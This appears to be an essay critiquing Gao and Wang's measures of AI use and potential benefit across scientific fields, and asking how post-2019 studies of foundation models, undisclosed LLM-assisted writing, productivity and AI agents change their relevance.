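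This invented example leaves out the discount. In AI titles, "detect object" has a share of 0.6 and "predict structure" 0.4. In biology titles, "predict structure" has a share of 0.2 and "regulate pathway" 0.8. Only "predict structure" is on both lists, so the overlap is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The same calculation for the AI list against itself gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Biology's score is 0.08 / 0.52, or about 0.15.

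This does not mean that AI could do 15% of biology. A field with the same mix of tasks as AI would score 1, and a field whose titles contained only "detect object" would score higher, at 0.6 / 0.52, or 1.15.

The division does not change how fields rank within a year. Gao and Wang include it so that they can compare years, but it also means that a field's score can rise because AI titles have become more varied. Suppose that AI researchers begin to write "track object" in half the titles where they would once have written "detect object". The AI shares are now 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the sum of their squares falls to 0.34. Biology's score rises from 0.15 to 0.24, although AI has become no more relevant to biology.

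The calculation includes no research outcomes. Gao and Wang say openly that they assume a field may benefit if its basic tasks match what AI does. This is a sensible starting point, but titles show only what researchers worked on. If AI researchers wrote thousands of papers on predicting structures, the score would be just as high even if their predictions were useless to biologists.

As a check, Gao and Wang compared fields' percentile ranks on the two scores and found a correlation of 0.891, which they take as a sign that both scores identify the fields that benefit most. This is weak validation because both scores draw on the wording of the same papers. For example, a biology paper called "Deep learning to detect objects in microscope images" would raise biology's direct AI use score through "deep learning" and its potential benefit score through "detect object". It may also be one of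 the AI papers that define what AI does, since a paper can belong to both an AI field and biology. A harder test would remove every paper with an AI n-gram from each field's list and check whether the correlation held.

The high correlation is also a problem for a measure of *potential*. If the score follows current use so closely, it adds little information about where AI could help but hasn't yet, which is what a funder would most want to know. In the preprint, Gao and Wang did examine fields where the two scores diverged, and found that fields with unusually high use for their potential tended to have more AI teaching and more collaboration with AI researchers. The main text of the journal version leaves this analysis out.

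Gao and Wang's most appealing example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The AlphaFold paper belongs to a field called "biological system", which has the highest potential benefit score in biology and ranks seventh among all fields outside computer science. This is encouraging, but AlphaFold is one famous success, and a proper test would also count high-scoring fields where AI helped little and low-scoring fields where it did help.

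### Closer to discovery

Bianchini and colleagues tried to measure originality by checking whether a paper introduced a new term that later papers used. The predicted probability was about 5% for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7–8% for those that used AI alone, and 16% for those that used both. These estimates adjust for the number of authors, their earlier citations, international collaboration, the prestige of the journal and the institution, and the year, country and subject, so a modest link between AI and new terms remains after controlling for several advantages of well-resourced teams. Bianchini and colleagues accept that abler researchers may still have adopted AI earlier.

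The sample contains only papers in the top 1% by citations, so the result may not hold for ordinary papers. The measure also partly reflects popularity, because a new term counts only if at least five later papers use it within five years. And AI researchers often name their models, which creates new terms. Names probably don't fully explain the link, though, because it persisted when Bianchini and colleagues left out computer science and when they used a measure of novelty that compares meanings instead of looking for new words.

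*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines what researchers did with AlphaFold by comparing proteins whose structures were already known with proteins that had no structural information before AlphaFold. Basic research on the previously unmapped proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others. Here AI drew researchers towards neglected subjects, the opposite of what Hao and colleagues fear. Scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and seem to have used the predictions to help them. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had shifted to the newly mapped proteins. AlphaFold seems to have helped basic biology before it helped medicine, and neither a hit rate nor a list of verb-noun pairs could have shown this difference.

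## Do findings from data ending in 2019 still apply?

Gao and Wang's data end in December 2019, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were nearly five years old when the paper came out. Gao and Wang acknowledge that the study misses the rise of foundation models, which are large pretrained models, including LLMs, that can be adapted to many tasks. Because AI research moves quickly, they see a need for "continuous monitoring and updates" of their estimates. No one is known to have recalculated either score with later data, but other researchers have studied the years since, and some of Gao and Wang's findings hold up much better than others.

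### Growth since 2019

The rise in AI use has continued since 2019. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that in 2024, among works that report any research method, 10.7% used AI methods in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. These figures come from abstracts, so the true levels are probably higher. Adoption grew in all 46 fields between 2005 and 2024, and at least fourfold in all but one.

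The broad order of fields also resembles Gao and Wang's. Computer science leads at 23.5%, while education and the arts and humanities are below 1%. These percentages support the direction of Gao and Wang's trend and the two ends of their ranking, but they can't confirm the size of the direct AI use scores, because those scores are not shares of papers.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an update. It covers 1,629 foundation models and about 522,000 papers that cite them. The team used an LLM to judge from the sentences around each citation whether the researchers had used the model, adapted it or only mentioned it. The share of all publications that used or adapted a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. Counting every citing paper as a user would have overestimated recent adoption by 160%, so engagement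 with AI can still be mistaken for adoption in studies of foundation models.

Much of the AI in these papers was not new. Vision models, which analyse images, made up nearly half of the use in 2024, and language models only 29%. The average model used in physics was 6.0 years old, so a 2024 paper using a model of that age used one from 2018. Trišović and colleagues also include image-recognition networks such as AlexNet, which Gao and Wang's period covers. The AI that scientists cite as a method therefore changed less between 2019 and 2024 than one might expect from the publicity around chatbots.

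### Help that authors don't mention

Scientists can ask a chatbot to fix a script, summarise papers or rewrite an introduction without citing the chatbot, and they have little reason to mention such help in an abstract. The direct AI use score would therefore miss this help even with current data.

Authors rarely mention their use of AI elsewhere either. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI use, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They also searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, when He and Bu estimate that roughly 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

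That ratio is rough, because they divided an estimated proportion of AI content by a share of papers. They also searched only methods sections and acknowledgements, and some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. But even if they missed nine disclosures out of ten, the rate would be only about 1%.

Researchers therefore estimate hidden use from changes in vocabulary. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with text written before ChatGPT. They had an LLM reduce each paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from it, which gave them human and machine versions of similar content. They counted how often each word appeared in each version.

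Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences and 3% of the sentences in this month's abstracts. If an LLM wrote a share *a* of the abstracts' sentences, the expected rate is 1% × (1 − *a*) + 11% × *a*. This equals 3% when *a* is 0.2, so an LLM wrote an estimated 20% of the sentences. Liang and colleagues use the whole vocabulary at once and choose the share that makes the observed sentences most probable.

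They estimated that by September 2024, LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. In tests with known mixtures of human and LLM text, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. Simple proofreading by an LLM raised the estimate by only about one point, so the method mostly detects heavier rewriting. It can't be used to identify which individual papers were written with an LLM's help.

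Comparisons between groups are less reliable. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied a single standard of AI-like wording to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By that standard, about 9% of the American text, almost none of the Russian text and 17% of the text in economics and management counted as AI-written, because some people already wrote in that style. Liang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fitting a separate model for each subject area, but they don't fit one for each country.

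The vocabulary also changes. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues report that use of "delve", a notorious sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. A detector that relied on such words would have shown a decline in AI writing that year even if there was none.

All these methods detect the use of AI in writing, not in research. A legal historian who has ChatGPT polish an abstract raises the estimate, but an astronomer who classifies galaxies with a neural network and writes without help does not. Mathematics is among the three disciplines with the highest direct AI use scores, yet Liang and colleagues found less LLM-modified text in its abstracts than in those of any other group they studied. Their estimates therefore can't extend Gao and Wang's series beyond 2019.

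### Output, prose and citations

LLMs may also bring benefits that a comparison of hit papers cannot measure. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints posted on three repositories between 2018 and June 2024. They assumed that an author adopted LLMs when an abstract first showed signs of LLM help, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs. Adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

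These gains may be overstated. Authors have to post a paper before anyone can detect LLM use in it, so the apparent date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the possibility that authors who adopt LLMs differ from those who don't.

Still, if even part of the increase is real, Gao and Wang's main measure would not show it. If every biologist wrote a third more papers, 5% of the papers would still count as hits.

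Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished prose has become a worse guide to quality. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among preprints without signs of LLM help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted preprints they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

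Readers who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation or university, as Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to do. Citations would then be a weaker measure of the work itself. LLM adopters also cite references that are about four months newer and have 2.3% less citation impact. These changes are small so far, but a citation premium from 2025 would not measure quite the same thing as one from 2015.

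Trišović and colleagues found a newer citation premium, for using larger models. In their data since 2020, papers using a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. Large models are expensive to run, so money is an obvious alternative explanation, as it is for Gao and Wang's premium.

### Who gains from LLMs

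Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest output gains among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, whose output rose 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. LLMs may have begun to reverse the disparity that Gao and Wang reported, but these gains alone don't establish that.

The gains for non-native English speakers neither confirm nor contradict Gao and Wang's earlier finding, because the groups are different. Gao and Wang were concerned with women and underrepresented minorities, a category that leaves out Asian scientists. A Black sociologist who grew up speaking English belongs to one of those minorities but has no language barrier for an LLM to remove.

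The pattern across disciplines is more relevant, since women and minorities were more numerous in disciplines with low direct AI use scores. LLMs' help with writing may be spread quite differently. The output gain was larger on SSRN than on arXiv, which mostly covers mathematics, physics and computing. If LLMs help most in the low-scoring disciplines, the old averages would understate what women now gain from AI. This is only a possibility, because the repositories differ in much more than discipline. A direct test would compare women and men in the same field before and after they began to use LLMs.

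*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives some grounds for optimism. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences in over two million biomedical papers rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. The increase was generally larger for scientists with fewer publications and citations, and those at lower-ranked institutions. Because Liu and colleagues compare changes over time, stable differences in national writing style are less of a problem than in a simple ranking of countries.

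Earlier advantages have not disappeared, however. First authors who had published AI research before 2023 increased their use of AI writing by a further 1.3 percentage points, a small difference that favours people who already knew AI. Liu and colleagues mainly measured who adopted the tools, not who benefited from them.

### A list of what AI could do in 2019

The potential AI benefit score is the most outdated measure, because its list of AI tasks stops in 2019. The ten tasks that Gao and Wang chart include "detect object", "track object" and "generate image", but none involves proving a theorem.

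In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover roughly one in eleven of those problems.

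This was hard to predict from adoption figures. In Castro-Torres and colleagues' data up to 2024, mathematics was the clearest exception to the exponential growth in AI methods. Anyone who projected those trends forward might have expected AI to change mathematics last.

Using newer titles would only partly correct the score. "Prove theorem" would gain weight only if AI researchers began to use it often in titles. A manuscript that solves a geometry problem also need not mention AI in its title. OpenAI released the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a database of publications might not include them.

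A more basic difficulty is that the list gives each task a share of AI research. This made some sense when researchers built one system to detect objects and another to translate text. But a general-purpose model can write code, summarise papers and prove theorems without a separate body of AI papers about each task, so the number of titles about a task is a very poor measure of how well AI can do it.

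Also in October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a step that *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* described as a stopgap response to AI. The limit will complicate later studies of productivity too. Kusumegi and colleagues counted authors' monthly preprints, and the limit now nearly caps that count on arXiv, unless co-authors take turns submitting.

### Wang on AI agents

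Wang's work has moved on to AI agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks with many steps. Kellogg Insight's *Can a New GPT Accelerate Human–AI Collaboration in Science?* (2026) describes SciSciGPT, a system Wang and colleagues built for metascience. One agent plans the work, three others search the literature, prepare data and run analyses, and a fifth checks the results. In a pilot study, the team gave the system and three human researchers the same tasks. The system finished most of them about ten times faster, and a panel of postdoctoral researchers rated its work higher on every measure.

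Three people are far too few to show how the system compares with metascientists in general, and the team accepts that the system needs a broader evaluation. But if agents can do this kind of analysis even moderately well, updating the 2019 scores every year should be fairly easy.

Agents also change the argument about training. Gao and Wang's recommendations assumed that scientists needed AI expertise, their own or a collaborator's, to use AI. SciSciGPT lets people without technical skills analyse data by asking questions in ordinary language. They may need to know less about building models, but they still have to recognise wrong answers. One researcher who tried it was uneasy about trusting it and said, "As a researcher, I'm responsible for all mistakes."

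Wang has become more concerned about this problem. In *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'* (*Nature*, 2026), Wang argues that complete automation should not be the central goal. The title adapts Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. Aeroplanes are faster, but they are harder to control and do more damage when they crash. Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026) quotes Wang's warning that "fast science without reflection risks converging on mistakes at scale." Wang wants a human researcher to act as "pilot-in-command" of a crew of agents, and thinks the agents' long-run value will depend partly on how differently they think from one another.

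The 2024 paper was mostly about disciplines and groups that AI might not reach. By 2026 Wang was also worried about what happens when many scientists rely on similar systems, which is closer to Hao and colleagues' fear that AI narrows science.

### A baseline or a different technology

The best argument for the old data is that researchers need to know what science was like before LLMs to measure what LLMs changed. Bekkerman and colleagues analysed 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure, topics and teamwork continued after 2022. For example, computer science papers had been growing more alike, but the trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Someone who looked only at papers from 2023 onwards could easily have blamed LLMs for the growing similarity.

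Biomedical papers also seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of the decline in diversity disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. Without data from earlier years and that check, the decline too might have been mistaken for an effect of LLMs.

Their results don't rule out that LLMs have greatly changed how scientists work. The data cover only three years after 2022, so a gradual change would be hard to detect. A paper can also have the usual length, sections and subject even if an LLM wrote the code and suggested the hypothesis.

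Gao and Wang measured AI use when researchers mostly applied AI to data and named it in their papers. Researchers now also use LLMs for reading, coding and writing, usually without acknowledgement, and in mathematics AI now produces the results themselves. A field's score from 2019 is of very little use to a university or funder interested in these newer uses. The scores are still informative for image analysis and other machine-learning methods, because those methods remained common in 2024.

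Even as a baseline, the scores should be used with care. All the abstracts up to 2019 predate ChatGPT, but many later ones contain LLM-written text, and an LLM may mention a method more or less readily than a human author would. A change in the count of AI phrases could therefore come partly from the use of LLMs to write abstracts. Liang and colleagues found less LLM-modified text in the methods and experiment sections of computer science papers than in their abstracts. Counting AI methods in those sections, in papers from before and after 2022, would reduce this problem and also find many uses of AI that abstracts leave out.
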